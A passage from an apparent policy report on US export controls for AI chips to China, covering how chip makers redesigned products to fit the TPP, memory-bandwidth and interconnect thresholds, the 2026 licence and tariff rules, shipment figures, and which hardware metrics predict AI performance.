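The independent laboratory that tests each shipment must confirm that the chips' TPP, memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth and memory capacity are no higher than the applicant stated. It doesn't have to check power consumption. The laboratory, not the exporter, chooses which chips to test. It must have its headquarters in the United States and do the tests there. BIS can disqualify a laboratory at any time and for any reason, and the exporter must then find another one before it can use the case-by-case policy again.

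The rule explicitly defines TPP as a theoretical maximum, but it leaves unclear whether the laboratory should measure total DRAM bandwidth as the peak rate or as the rate a test program achieves, which is always somewhat lower. For a chip with a peak of 6,700 gigabytes per second, the choice could decide whether it qualifies. A manufacturer could also meet the limit by running the memory below its rated speed, so the laboratory would have to check whether a buyer could raise the speed again.

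Another gap is that the rule sets no limit on interconnect bandwidth, so a designer could add distant memory through links that count as interconnect and stay below the memory bandwidth limit of 6,500. However, the applicant must disclose the link speed, and BIS can refuse the licence because of it.

### Capacity and bandwidth

Memory capacity and bandwidth often rise together because each added HBM stack increases both. But manufacturers can raise capacity alone by putting more layers of DRAM in a stack with the same number of data lines. The January rule requires companies to disclose capacity but doesn't limit it.

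The effect of memory capacity on speed depends on how tightly a model fits. If a single H100 runs the 70-gigabyte model with conversations of 10,000 tokens, only 10 gigabytes remain for caches. That is enough for six conversations, and the chip can generate at most 250 tokens per second in total. If Nvidia doubled the capacity to 160 gigabytes without changing the bandwidth, the chip could hold 54 conversations and generate about 1,140 tokens per second.

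In a server with eight chips, the same change would raise the total only from about 14,600 to 15,500 tokens per second, and each user would wait twice as long for a token. The weights already take up a small share of that server's memory, so nearly all the new space goes to caches, which the chips must read in full for every token. A limit on bandwidth therefore restrains large installations fairly well even without a limit on capacity. It is less effective against a buyer with a few chips, who may care most about whether a model fits in memory.

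### Harmless products with fast memory

Games and scientific simulations also benefit from fast memory. Nvidia's RTX 5090, a 2025 gaming card, reaches about 1,790 gigabytes per second with GDDR7 memory. That is far below the limit of 6,500 but above the 1,400 figure that Intel reportedly gave its customers. If BIS made 1,400 a general threshold, it would need an exemption for consumer products like the one it added for TPP, and it would face the same difficulty in judging what a chip is for.

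Weather models and many other simulations do little arithmetic on each number they fetch, so memory bandwidth often limits their speed as well. A threshold on memory bandwidth alone would therefore cover scientific processors that are of little use for AI. BIS avoids this in the January rule by considering memory bandwidth only for chips that already need a licence.

The 2024 BIS rule on HBM can affect harmless products more directly, since some consumer electronics contain HBM. BIS therefore allowed exports of HBM that is already part of a product that raises no concern of its own.

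### Chips that do without DRAM

A designer can avoid a limit on DRAM bandwidth by keeping the model in SRAM, a faster kind of memory that sits on the processor die. Processors normally use SRAM only for small caches because it takes up much more silicon per byte than DRAM, but the chip company Groq designed its first "language processing unit" (LPU) around it. Groq advertised on-chip bandwidth of up to 80,000 gigabytes per second for the LPU, which is more than twelve times the January limit but doesn't count as DRAM bandwidth.

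The drawback is limited memory capacity. According to damnang2's blog post *The Inference Chip Architecture Map*, Groq's chip holds 230 megabytes, and the wafer-sized chip from its competitor Cerebras holds 44 gigabytes. A 70-gigabyte model would need at least 305 Groq chips, not counting space for conversations, so the speed of the links between them would matter a great deal.

These chips have become more important since Nvidia paid $20 billion for Groq's technology. TechInsights' *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026) describes the resulting Groq 3 LPU as a chip without HBM, built in response to the memory bottleneck in decode. Nvidia pairs it with its Vera Rubin GPUs, which handle the rest of the work.

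News organisations have twice reported that Nvidia planned to sell LPUs in China, and Nvidia has denied both reports. Huang called the first "totally false" in March 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia disputes allegation it is preparing a custom version of Groq inferencing* (2026). In August, Liu reported in The Information's *Nvidia Plots China Comeback With New AI Chip*, citing two Nvidia employees, that Nvidia would start small shipments by the end of the year and that several Chinese customers had placed orders.

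According to the report covered in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia denies report it will ship Groq-based LPUs to China by year-end*, Nvidia left the Groq 3's silicon unchanged because it already complied with US rules. Since China can't buy Vera Rubin, Nvidia supposedly rewrote the software instead so that the LPU could work with processors available there.

Nvidia responded that it had no LPU sales in China and "no China-specific LPU product in our roadmap", according to Reuters' *Nvidia Denies Report it is Rolling Out China AI Chip By Year-End* (2026). Tom's Hardware observed that this denial was narrower than Huang's in March. Nvidia's new statement doesn't clearly rule out later sales of the standard LPU. The orders also depend on the Chinese government, which has blocked purchases of American chips before.

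Even if the plan was real, "complied with US rules" could mean either that the chip needs no licence or that it needs one and qualifies for case-by-case review. SRAM doesn't exempt a chip from the TPP thresholds. Groq rated its first LPU at up to 750 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives a TPP of 6,000 and puts it in the stricter tier. Memory speed is the main advantage of such a chip, but the memory limit in the January rule would not stop BIS from considering it.

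BIS could not close this gap simply by counting SRAM bandwidth. Every modern processor has SRAM caches, and their combined bandwidth in an ordinary AI chip can also exceed 6,500 gigabytes per second. A minimum SRAM capacity wouldn't separate the two kinds of chip either, because the 192-megabyte cache in Huawei's second-generation Ascend is nearly as large as the memory of Groq's first LPU. A limit on interconnect bandwidth would work better, since a large model has to run across hundreds of chips like Groq's, and they must pass data to one another for every token.

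## How have chip makers redesigned products to fit each threshold?

Nvidia, AMD and Intel have altered about a dozen products to fit US thresholds since October 2022. In the table below, the time to launch runs from the rule announcement or private BIS letter that set the limit. Link speeds include PCI Express because the 2022 limit counted all of a chip's inputs and outputs.

| Product | Launch | Time to launch | Main quantity cut | Value | Limit | Share of limit |
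|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A800 | November 2022 | 1 month | Link speed (GB/s) | 464 | 600 | 77% |
| Nvidia H800 | March 2023 | 5 months | Link speed (GB/s) | 528 | 600 | 88% |
| Intel Gaudi 2, China version | July 2023 | 9 months | Link speed (GB/s) | 589 | 600 | 98% |
| Nvidia RTX 4090D | December 2023 | 2 months | TPP | 4,707 | 4,800 | 98% |
| Nvidia H20 | Early 2024 | About 4 months | TPP | 2,368 | 2,400 | 99% |
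| Nvidia L20 | Early 2024 | About 4 months | Performance density | 3.14 | 3.2 | 98% |
| Nvidia L2 | Early 2024 | About 4 months | TPP | 1,544 | 1,600 | 97% |
| AMD MI308 | 2024 | – | TPP | – | 4,800 | – |
| Intel Gaudi 3, China versions | Planned for 2024 | – | TPP | – | 4,800 | – |
| Nvidia RTX 5090D | January 2025 | 15 months | TPP | 4,750 | 4,800 | 99% |
| Nvidia RTX 5090D V2 | August 2025 | 4 months | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | 1,344 | 1,400 | 96% |
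| Nvidia RTX Pro 6000D | September 2025 | 5 months | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | 1,398 | 1,400 | 99.9% |
| Nvidia RTX Pro 5500 | September 2026 | 17 months | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | 1,398 | 1,400 | 99.9% |
| Nvidia B30A | Proposed in 2025 | – | Half of a B300 | About 30,000 TPP | 1,600 | About 19 times |

Nine of the eleven products on sale with a known score are within 4 percent of the limit. The B30A, by contrast, is far above the limit because Nvidia hoped that the government would approve it.

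### Slower links

Nvidia announced the A800 a month after the October 2022 rule. BIS had told the company in a letter on 26 August that it would need licences for the A100 and H100, so Nvidia had about ten weeks to respond. It didn't need a new chip. Each NVLink connection carries 50 gigabytes per second, counting both directions. The A100 has 12 connections and the H100 has 18. The Chinese versions, the A800 and H800, run at 400 gigabytes per second, which corresponds to eight. Nvidia could have kept two more on the A800 and one more on the H800 and still stayed below the rule's limit of 600 gigabytes per second on total transfer speed.

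The A800 kept the A100's arithmetic speed and memory. The H800 also lost nearly all of the H100's 64-bit arithmetic speed, which slows physical simulations but hardly affects AI.

Intel's Gaudi 2 connects to other chips through 24 Ethernet ports of 100 gigabits per second. Together they carry exactly 600 gigabytes per second, counting both directions, which was enough to trigger the rule. Intel removed three ports from the Chinese version but otherwise kept the chip's AI performance.

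Chinese companies could buy the A800 for eleven months, the H800 for seven and the altered Gaudi 2 for three before BIS dropped the interconnect bandwidth condition. In August 2023, the Financial Times reported that Chinese internet companies had ordered about 100,000 A800s for delivery that year, worth $1 billion, and another $4 billion of Nvidia chips for 2024. BIS issued the new rule before most of the 2024 chips were due.

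### Slower arithmetic

Details of the H20, L20 and L2 reached the press about three weeks after the October 2023 rule, though customers had to wait until early 2024 to order the H20. Each of the three chips fits a different part of the rule:

- The H20 has a large die, so it can approach a TPP of 2,400 with a density of only 2.9.
- The L20 has a smaller die of 609 square millimetres, so it reaches the density limit of 3.2 first, at a TPP of 1,912.
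- The L2 has a density of about 5.2, which is far too high for the range above 1,600 TPP, but its TPP of 1,544 means that density doesn't matter.

Nvidia disabled 54 of the H100's 132 working processing units to make the H20. That alone would leave 59 percent of the H100's arithmetic speed, but the H20 has only 15 percent, so Nvidia must also have slowed the matrix units in the remaining 78 to about a quarter of their normal speed. It restored NVLink to full speed and improved the memory because the rule limited neither. The H20 was therefore much worse than the H800 for training but, as the previous section explained, often better for generating text.

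Gaming cards needed smaller changes. The RTX 4090 has a TPP of about 5,285, and Nvidia could have sold it in China after notifying BIS. Instead, Nvidia disabled 11 percent of the card's cores and kept the same memory, and the resulting RTX 4090D didn't require notice.

For the next generation, Nvidia left the cores alone and slowed only their AI arithmetic. It advertises 3,352 trillion AI operations per second for the RTX 5090 and 2,375 trillion for the 5090D. Those figures count sparse 4-bit operations, so the 5090D's dense speed is half as high:

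TPP = 2,375 ÷ 2 × 4 bits = 4,750

By the same calculation, the RTX 5090 has a TPP of 6,704. Nvidia launched the two cards together in January 2025. It knew the limit while it was preparing the whole product line, so the 15 months in the table don't measure how fast it could react.

In early 2024, US officials reportedly told AMD that the MI309, a chip it had designed for China, was still too powerful to sell without a licence. AMD then sold the weaker MI308, a relative of its MI300X. The MI300X has roughly 2,400 square millimetres of countable silicon, because AMD stacks its processor dies on top of large dies that handle memory and communication. A version that kept all of this silicon could have a TPP of up to 3,840, 62 percent more than the H20, and stay below the density limit of 1.6. AMD chose this stacked design for other reasons, but it allows a higher TPP under the density rule.

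Intel planned two Chinese versions of its Gaudi 3 for June and September 2024. It kept the 128 gigabytes of memory but halved the rated power of the main model from 900 to 450 watts. At 16 bits the original Gaudi 3 has a TPP of about 29,000, so Intel had to cut the chip's arithmetic speed by at least 84 percent to get below 4,800.

### Slower memory

The April 2025 letter made memory bandwidth the quantity to reduce. Four months later, Nvidia replaced the RTX 5090D with a version that had the same arithmetic speed but 25% less memory (24 gigabytes instead of 32) and 25% less bandwidth (1,344 gigabytes per second instead of 1,792). This suggests that Nvidia treated the reported limit of 1,400 gigabytes per second as binding for gaming cards too, although no published rule applied it to them.

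The RTX Pro 6000D, a server product, used GDDR memory instead of HBM, and its bandwidth of 1,398 gigabytes per second was just below the limit. The RTX Pro 5500, which Nvidia released in September 2026, has the same bandwidth and 84 gigabytes of memory, according to Kuai Keji's *84GB GDDR7！英伟达RTX PRO 5500 Blackwell专业显卡登场* (2026). Akamai's *RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition*, a copy of Nvidia's data sheet for a card that hasn't been cut down, lists 1,597 gigabytes per second and 96 gigabytes. Both of the RTX Pro 5500's figures are seven-eighths of these, as they would be if Nvidia had left out an eighth of the memory chips and their connections.

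*NVIDIA's Beastly RTX Pro 5500 Blackwell Packs 84GB GDDR7* (Lilly, 2026) reports that the new card has 21,760 cores, as many as the RTX 5090. Even if Nvidia slowed the cores until the card's TPP matched the 5090D's 4,750, a die of about 750 square millimetres would give it a performance density of 6.3, enough to require a licence for a data-centre chip. The card can avoid that requirement because Nvidia sells it for workstations, which are powerful professional computers. Yet *Nvidia blames "outdated" curbs as China orders $35bn of RTX PRO 5500s* (Stan, 2026) reports that Chinese companies plan to use it mainly to run AI models for their customers. Memory bandwidth may be the card's most prominent limit, but its access to China also depends on the exemption for products not "designed or marketed" for data centres.

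Nvidia scaled the B30A down from its best product rather than designing it to fit a limit in the rules. The design followed a remark by President Trump in August 2025 that he might allow a Blackwell chip with 30 to 50 percent taken off. *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (Adamson, Khan and colleagues, 2025) describes a chip with one processor die and four HBM stacks, half as many of each as the B300. It would have half the B300's performance at about half the price, so a buyer could make up the difference by ordering twice as many. It would still have more than twelve times the H20's TPP.

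### The same silicon with parts switched off

Nearly all of these products use dies that the chip makers already made for other customers, so the chip makers could respond in months rather than the years it usually takes to design a new chip.

An H20 and an H100 contain the same kind of die, so an inspector who photographed the silicon or counted wafers at the factory could not tell which one the manufacturer was going to sell. The inspector would have to run the finished chip and measure its speed. Even then, a slow result would show only how the chip was set up on the day of the test.

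A manufacturer can make a reduction permanent by burning out tiny fuses on the die, or it can impose the limit through software that controls the chip. Software limits can be undone, sometimes by mistake. In 2021, Nvidia limited the RTX 3060's speed at cryptocurrency mining so that miners would leave the card to gamers, but within weeks it accidentally released a driver that removed the limit. BIS anticipated such reversals in its 2022 rule by covering chips that a buyer could program to exceed the link threshold. There is no well-documented case of a buyer restoring an H800 or H20 to full speed, but a laboratory that wants to rule out the possibility needs to know how the manufacturer disabled the circuits.

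Nvidia could make a weaker Blackwell chip by using one processor die instead of two, as in the B30A, or by disabling cores, as Adamson and colleagues note. The two versions might have the same TPP, but only the B30A would be simple to verify, because an X-ray of the package would show the single die and no driver can add a second one.

### Chinese designers and foreign foundries

US rules also cover many chips that foreign factories make with American technology. This gave Chinese companies that design their own processors a reason to lower those chips' specifications too, because they could lose access to TSMC if they exceeded the threshold.

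Biren, a Shanghai company, announced its BR100 chip two months before the 2022 rule. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) lists the chip's speed as 1,024 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives a TPP of 16,384, slightly more than the H100's. TSMC reportedly stopped making the chip while it worked out whether the rule applied. The Financial Times then found that Biren had changed the link speed on its website from 640 to 576 gigabytes per second. The difference of 64 gigabytes per second matches the speed of one of the chip's eight direct links, so Biren could have met the threshold by switching one link off, with no loss of arithmetic speed. Alibaba was reportedly altering one of its own processors at the same time.

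Despite the change, the BR100 never went into large-scale production, according to Blablová and Rahman. In October 2023, the US government put Biren on the Entity List, which names companies that need a licence to receive American technology. The new TPP threshold would have covered the chip anyway.

Two other Chinese designers, MetaX and Enflame, reportedly submitted weaker designs to TSMC in late 2023. Reducing a chip's performance hurts such companies more than it hurts Nvidia, which can sell the full version to the rest of the world. A Chinese designer that depends on TSMC has to offer the weaker chip to its main customers, who may be able to buy a better one from Huawei.

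### Sales and write-downs

Blablová and Rahman cite an estimate that about a million Nvidia GPUs legally reached China in 2024, compared with the 200,000 Ascend 910B chips that Huawei reportedly made that year. They describe most of the Nvidia chips as H800s and H20s, but the H800 had needed a licence since October 2023, so the H20 probably made up most of the total.

Nvidia's revenue from China, including Hong Kong, was about $17 billion across all products in the year to January 2025. In the following quarter it sold $4.6 billion of H20s before the April letter stopped deliveries, and it couldn't ship another $2.5 billion. The company warned that it might lose $5.5 billion on stock and purchase commitments, but it wrote off only $4.5 billion because it could reuse some of the materials. AMD wrote off about $800 million for the MI308.

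These losses show the risk of designing a chip to fit a threshold. Nvidia could not convert its finished H20s into H100s, and few customers outside China wanted a chip with such low arithmetic speed.

Nvidia gained little when the US government let H20 sales resume in July 2025, because Chinese regulators then banned purchases of the H20 and the RTX Pro 6000D. Adamson and colleagues suggest that Beijing wanted to promote domestic chips or press Washington for a better offer. H20 sales were only about $50 million in the quarter to October, according to VectorShift's summary of Nvidia's earnings call. AMD sold about $390 million of MI308 chips to China in the last quarter of 2025.

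### Thresholds drawn around existing chips

In January 2026, the US government fitted its limits to products already on sale, reversing the usual order. AMD's MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900, just below the new limit of 21,000 for case-by-case review. Neither it nor Nvidia's H200 needed any changes.

The January rule discourages chip makers from designing special models for China because it ties a chip's quota for China to its American sales. Nvidia's H20 made money because its customers had no legal access to anything better. American customers can buy better chips, so a company would struggle to sell them a reduced one. A manufacturer could still offer a modest chip at a low price in both countries.

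The quota applies only to chips that need a licence, so a company can still design a product for China that stays below the licensing thresholds. This may be why the RTX Pro 5500 became more important to Chinese buyers than any licensed chip.

The tariff from the same month follows the two approved products even more closely:

| | H200 | First tariff band | MI325X | Second tariff band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
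| TPP | About 15,800 | 14,000–17,500 | About 20,900 | 20,800–21,100 |
| Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | 4,800 | 4,500–5,000 | 6,000 | 5,800–6,200 |

Pillsbury's *Trump Administration Takes Several Trade Actions Targeting Advanced AI Semiconductors* (2026) explains that the case-by-case export policy covers only exports from the United States, while TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan. Nvidia therefore has to bring the chips into the United States, where a laboratory tests samples and the importer owes a 25 percent tariff, before it can send them to China. Chips for American data centres, research, start-ups and most other domestic uses are exempt, so the tariff falls mainly on chips bound for China. This gives the government a share of those sales without directly taxing exports, which the US Constitution forbids.

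Chip makers could easily redesign products to escape the narrow bands, since changing either TPP or memory bandwidth is enough and the changes needed are small compared with a 25 percent duty. AMD could get the MI325X out of its band by reducing its TPP by about 0.6 percent. Nvidia could get the H200 out by cutting its memory bandwidth by a little over 6 percent or raising it by a little over 4 percent.

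The export rule makes such a change less attractive, because the company would have to explain it to BIS and sell the altered version in the United States. Importing the chips temporarily for testing may be a simpler way to reduce the cost, since Pillsbury points out that US customs rules allow such goods in duty-free. A tariff with such narrow bands works only while the government has other ways to stop companies from altering chips to fall outside them.

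### What reached China in 2026

Anadolu Agency's *ABD Temsilciler Meclisi, Çin'e yapay zeka çipi ihracatına yönelik lisans bilgilerini yayımladı* (2026) reports that by 11 May 2026, BIS had approved 21 licence applications to export Nvidia and AMD chips to China. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026), the approvals covered more than 879,000 chips, about a quarter of the 3.4 million that companies had asked to sell. BIS approved all 150,000 chips requested for Tencent but 75,000 of the 949,000 requested for Alibaba. Both companies are on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies.

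Deliveries of these chips were still negligible in July, according to Li's *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (2026). By then, the main obstacle was the Chinese government. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters story, cites an earlier report that China might approve fewer than 200,000 H200s in total. Officials wanted companies to train models on H200s and run the finished models on Chinese processors.

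The first H200s imported under Chinese licences arrived in August. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reports that US licences allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, but each had to keep most of them outside the mainland. By November, several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each, while about 600,000 were still in Hong Kong.

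Nvidia reported $2.4 billion of licensed chip sales to China for the quarter to 25 October, about 2 percent of the revenue it had forecast for that quarter. Colette Kress, the company's interim chief executive, then announced without giving a reason that it had stopped shipping these chips, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

The $2.4 billion is hard to reconcile with a stockpile of 600,000 chips in Hong Kong, because it would come to only $4,000 per chip, a small fraction of the price of an H200. Either Nvidia had not yet counted most of those chips as sales, or the stockpile figure, which comes from two unnamed people, is too high.

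Demand for the RTX Pro 5500 was much stronger. China's industry ministry asked large technology companies in September how many they wanted to buy, according to The News International's *China weighs allowing ByteDance, Alibaba to purchase new Nvidia RTX Pro 5500* (2026). By late October, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had reportedly ordered more than 3 million at about $11,400 each, and orders from all Chinese customers had passed 6 million. Stan reports that Nvidia could make at most 3 million worldwide in 2027 and had told partners to expect 5 to 10 percent of what they asked for. Radar Digital's *Nvidia* (2026) put deliveries by early 2027 at only tens of thousands.

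A year earlier, the same companies had shown little interest in the RTX Pro 6000D, which has the same memory bandwidth, because they were hoping the US government would allow something better. Orders for a reduced chip therefore depend heavily on what else buyers expect to get, and are a poor guide to its usefulness.

### Evasion or compliance?

Critics see these products as evasion, because manufacturers study each rule and remove only what they must. The A800 and H800 are the best evidence for this view. BIS wanted to limit China's ability to train advanced models, but within six months Chinese companies could buy chips that trained them almost as well as the banned ones. Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, made the same complaint in December 2023, when she warned that if a company redesigned a chip around a cut-off and it still allowed AI work, she would put export controls on it the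 next day.

The other view is that companies that stayed below the thresholds complied with the law, since BIS publishes thresholds so that exporters can tell what they may sell. About a week after her warning, Raimondo herself said that Nvidia could and should sell AI chips to China, apart from the most powerful ones. By 2023, BIS also knew how companies would respond. It could have set a lower threshold or required a licence for every data-centre chip, but it decided to allow some trade.

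A redesigned chip is better judged by how much of the restricted ability it kept than by how close it comes to the limit, since any company would offer as much performance as the law allows. The H800 kept nearly all of the H100's value for training, so it defeated the purpose of the 2022 rule even though it was legal. The H20 lost 85 percent of the H100's arithmetic speed, which is what the 2023 rule was meant to restrict. It became a concern mainly because generating text came to matter more than BIS had expected. The RTX Pro 5500 is harder to defend because it is sold for professional workstations, but Chinese internet companies are likely to use it for very different work.

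The companies had little reason to hold back. If Nvidia had declined to sell the H800, Intel and AMD could have sold their own chips under the same rule. BIS could change the rule, but it took a year to respond to the A800 and restricted the H20 only about 14 months after the first orders. By then, Chinese companies had probably received around a million H20s.

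## Which hardware figures best predict how fast a chip runs AI work?

How fast a chip runs a program depends largely on how many operations the program performs on each byte it fetches from memory. Engineers compare that number with the chip's ridge point:

ridge point = peak operations per second ÷ memory bandwidth in bytes per second

Memory bandwidth limits a program's speed if the program performs fewer operations per byte than the chip's ridge point, and peak throughput limits it if the program performs more. *Think Before You Grid-Search* (2026), which analyzes a DeepSeek model running on 16 H20s, puts the 8-bit ridge point at about 74 operations per byte for the H20 and 590 for the H100.

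Below 74 operations per byte, memory bandwidth limits both chips, and the H20 is about 19 percent faster because it has 19 percent more bandwidth. It stays ahead up to about 88. Between 88 and 590, the H100 goes from equal speed to 6.7 times as fast, so neither memory bandwidth nor TPP alone predicts the difference. Above 590, arithmetic limits both chips, and the H100 remains 6.7 times as fast, the same ratio as their TPP scores. Prefill is far above 590 operations per byte. Decode is usually below 74, though a server handling many short conversations can exceed that.

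Versions of the same chip can have different ridge points. *Dissecting GPU Utilization for LLM Inference on Nvidia Hopper* (2026) tests the H100 NVL, which has 16 percent less TPP than the standard H100 but 16 percent more memory bandwidth. The paper also examines a limit that neither figure reflects. The chip's main 16-bit matrix instruction always works on 64 rows of numbers. If a small group of users fills only 16 of them, the chip wastes three-quarters of the arithmetic unless the software arranges the matrices differently.

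### Simulated chips that comply with the rules

Manufacturers have built only a few chips to fit US thresholds, so existing products don't show how good a compliant chip could be. Ning and Wentzlaff (2025), in *Chip Architectures Under Advanced Computing Sanctions*, studied hypothetical chips instead. They worked out which chip features the rules limit, varied the design within those limits, and estimated how fast the resulting chips would run large language models. Their baseline was a chip that the rules restrict.

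The optimised designs were 4 percent faster than the restricted chip in prefill and 27 percent faster in decode. The rules in the study limited TPP, interconnect bandwidth and performance density, but not the memory bandwidth of a finished chip. Prefill depends mainly on arithmetic, so the rules left designers little room to improve it. Designers had much more room to improve decode, and Nvidia had already used that room in the H20.

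The decode result is more reliable than the prefill result. Simulators simplify a chip's behaviour, which introduces errors. *A Hardware Evaluation Framework for Large Language Model Inference* (Zhang, Ning and colleagues, 2023) describes a simulator whose estimates for language-model inference differed from real hardware by 4.1 percent on average. An error of that size could not explain the 27 percent decode gain, but it could explain the whole prefill gain, unless it affected both designs equally and cancelled out.

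Chips with the same peak throughput can differ greatly in how long they take to do the same work. When Ning and Wentzlaff combined peak throughput with limits on other design features, the range of times became up to 42.4 times narrower.

As an invented example, suppose that chips with the same peak throughput take anywhere from 10 to 52.4 milliseconds to do a task. If officials also specify a feature that matters for the task, such as memory bandwidth, the remaining chips might all take between 20 and 21 milliseconds. That narrows the range from 42.4 milliseconds to 1, so officials know much better what kind of chip they are allowing.

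The figure of 42.4 is the best case, and it depends on which hypothetical chips the researchers included. For a legal limit, the speed of the fastest compliant chip matters more than the width of the range, because a company designing a chip for export would not choose a slow design. An extra condition helps if it excludes the fastest chip, and the decode result suggests that the conditions in force at the time did not do so.

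More specialised chips could make a single threshold even less informative. *SPAD* (2025) simulates separate chips for prefill and decode, the two stages of inference. Each chip omits hardware that its stage hardly uses. The prefill chips are 8 percent faster at prefill than a simulated H100 and cost 52 percent less. The decode chips keep 97 percent of the H100's decode performance with a 28 percent lower power rating. If a rule applied only to chips with both high TPP and high memory bandwidth, a buyer might get around it by combining the two kinds.

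### Gaming chips that are poor at AI

BIS's exemption for consumer products depends on whether a company designed or marketed a chip for data centres. IAPS's *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?* points out that some gaming GPUs can do demanding AI work yet remain largely exempt. Ning and Wentzlaff propose classifying chips by their architecture instead, so that a chip qualifies as a gaming product only if its design makes it inherently poor at AI.

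Such a rule could, for example, limit the size of the matrix units or the caches that supply them, without restricting the circuits that draw images. A laboratory could check these features, and a manufacturer couldn't avoid the limit by describing a chip as a workstation product, as Nvidia does with the RTX Pro 5500. Ning (2025) argues in *Computer Architecture Under Economic Constraints* that the current rules seem counterintuitive to chip designers, who normally try to get the most performance from the least silicon.

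Under the proposal, a strict limit would make many recent games run worse, because they use matrix units to sharpen images and generate extra frames. Nvidia also uses the same dies in gaming and professional cards, so it would have to design a separate gaming die or permanently disable parts of the existing one. The advantage over a TPP limit is that officials could choose to restrict features that matter a great deal for AI and much less for games.

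### How fast each figure goes out of date

Del Sozzo and colleagues fitted exponential curves to the FP16 throughput and memory bandwidth of 102 Nvidia data-centre GPUs released from 2007 to 2025. On these curves, throughput grows 62.3 percent a year, doubling every 1.43 years, and memory bandwidth grows 22.6 percent a year, doubling every 3.41 years.

Because throughput grew faster than memory bandwidth, the 16-bit ridge point rose by about a third each year. A program with a fixed number of operations per byte is therefore more likely to be limited by memory bandwidth on a new chip than on an old one. Over time, TPP becomes a worse predictor of how fast such programs run.

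Estimates of throughput growth depend on which chips are included and how their processing units are counted. The research group Epoch AI found that 16-bit throughput grew by only 36 percent a year. It used a broader sample of 170 devices and counted matrix units separately from general-purpose cores, whereas Del Sozzo and colleagues combine the two because they compete for the same space on the die. At Epoch's rate, the best chip in five years would have less than 5 times today's throughput instead of 11 times. A throughput threshold would still go out of date faster than one on memory bandwidth.

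For thresholds, the best chips matter more than the average. When Del Sozzo and colleagues looked only at each year's top chip, they found that memory bandwidth doubled every 2.68 years instead of every 3.41.

Memory bandwidth rose much faster than the trend in Nvidia's latest generation of chips. *Evaluating Inference Compute for Generative AI* (2026) lists about 8,000 gigabytes per second for the B300 and more than 20,000 for its successor, Rubin, which Nvidia began producing in volume in the second half of 2026. At the average growth rate for all 102 chips, that increase would have taken about four and a half years.

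Rubin's memory bandwidth is therefore at least three times the 6,500 gigabytes per second that BIS set in January 2026 as the limit for case-by-case review. Nvidia claims about 50,000 trillion FP4 operations per second for the chip. If that figure counts only dense operations, Rubin's TPP is 200,000, or 9.5 times the January limit of 21,000. The memory limit has gone out of date more slowly, but officials can't assume that it will last for several years.

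### How large is the gap between American and exportable chips?

Del Sozzo and colleagues calculated that the gap in TPP fell from 23.6 to 3.54 when the government agreed to H200 exports, but the gap is different when measured in other quantities. The next table compares the B300, the best American chip in their study, with the H20 and the H200, the best exportable chips before and after that decision.

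| Quantity | B300 compared with H20 | B300 compared with H200 |
|---|---|---|
| TPP | 23.6 | 3.54 |
| FP8 operations per second | 15.2 | 2.3 |
| TPP per dollar | 5.16 | 2.57 |
| Memory bandwidth | 2.0 | 1.7 |

Measured by memory bandwidth, the gap was only a factor of 2 even before the government allowed the H200. The policy change therefore looks large in TPP and modest in memory bandwidth. Both descriptions are accurate, but TPP is more relevant to training and prefill, and memory bandwidth is more relevant to most decode work.

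The growth rates let us convert these gaps into years. Throughput doubles every 1.43 years, so it takes 6.5 years to grow by a factor of 23.6. Memory bandwidth takes 3.4 years to double. For the H200, the gap is almost the same by either measure, at 2.6 years by TPP and 2.5 years by memory bandwidth.

The two quantities disagree about the H20 because Nvidia designed it to fit a limit on one of them. They agree about the H200, which Nvidia designed for the general market and which has a more usual balance of arithmetic and memory. This suggests that one figure can be an adequate guide to chips that no rule has influenced, but becomes misleading once manufacturers start designing around it. (The conversion is rough, since the TPP gap includes the B300's unusually fast FP4 units and the growth rate is for FP16.)

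The gaps have grown since that study. Rubin has about 4 times the H200's memory bandwidth, and Nvidia claims it has almost 13 times the TPP.

### Do measured results match the TPP ranking?

MLPerf is a set of standard AI tasks that companies and researchers use to compare hardware. *Defying Moore*, an article in the magazine Communications of the ACM, uses six of these tasks to test how well specifications predict the speed of Nvidia's A100 relative to the older V100. It measures how much of its running time the V100 spends on each kind of work, then combines the specifications in proportion:

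speedup = 1 ÷ (arithmetic share ÷ arithmetic speedup + memory share ÷ memory speedup)

The A100 has about 2.6 times the V100's arithmetic speed and 1.7 times its memory bandwidth. BERT, an early language model, spent 72 percent of its time on work that arithmetic limited, and the method treats the other 28 percent as limited by memory. The formula then predicts a speedup of 2.3:

1 ÷ (0.72 ÷ 2.6 + 0.28 ÷ 1.7) ≈ 2.3

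The measured speedup was 2.1. The prediction was also close for most of the other tasks, but not for a recommendation system, which ran 1.2 times as fast on the A100 instead of the predicted 1.8. That program spent most of its time on operations that kept neither the arithmetic units nor the memory connection busy, and more TPP or memory bandwidth does little to speed up such operations.

*An Inquiry into Datacenter TCO for LLM Inference with FP8* (2025) finds that Nvidia's H100 was up to twice as fast as Intel's Gaudi 2 in prefill with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Intel rates the Gaudi 2 at 865 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so the H100 has about 2.3 times its TPP.

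For Huawei's Ascend 910C, even the specifications are uncertain. The Next Platform had to fill "substantial gaps" in the public information about Ascend chips for its article *The Separate But Equal AI Realms Of China And The US*. However, Huawei's engineers have published speed measurements in *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384*. The paper reports that each 910C running DeepSeek-R1 processed 6,688 prompt tokens per second in prefill, assuming an ideal division of the work among chips, and generated 1,943 tokens per second in decode. It compares these results with DeepSeek's published figures for the H800 of 7,839 in prefill and 2,325 in decode.

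| Comparison | TPP ratio | Memory bandwidth ratio | Measured speed ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 to V100, six MLPerf tasks | 2.5 | 1.7 | 1.2 to 2.2 |
| H100 to Gaudi 2, prefill | 2.3 | 1.4 | Up to 2.0 |
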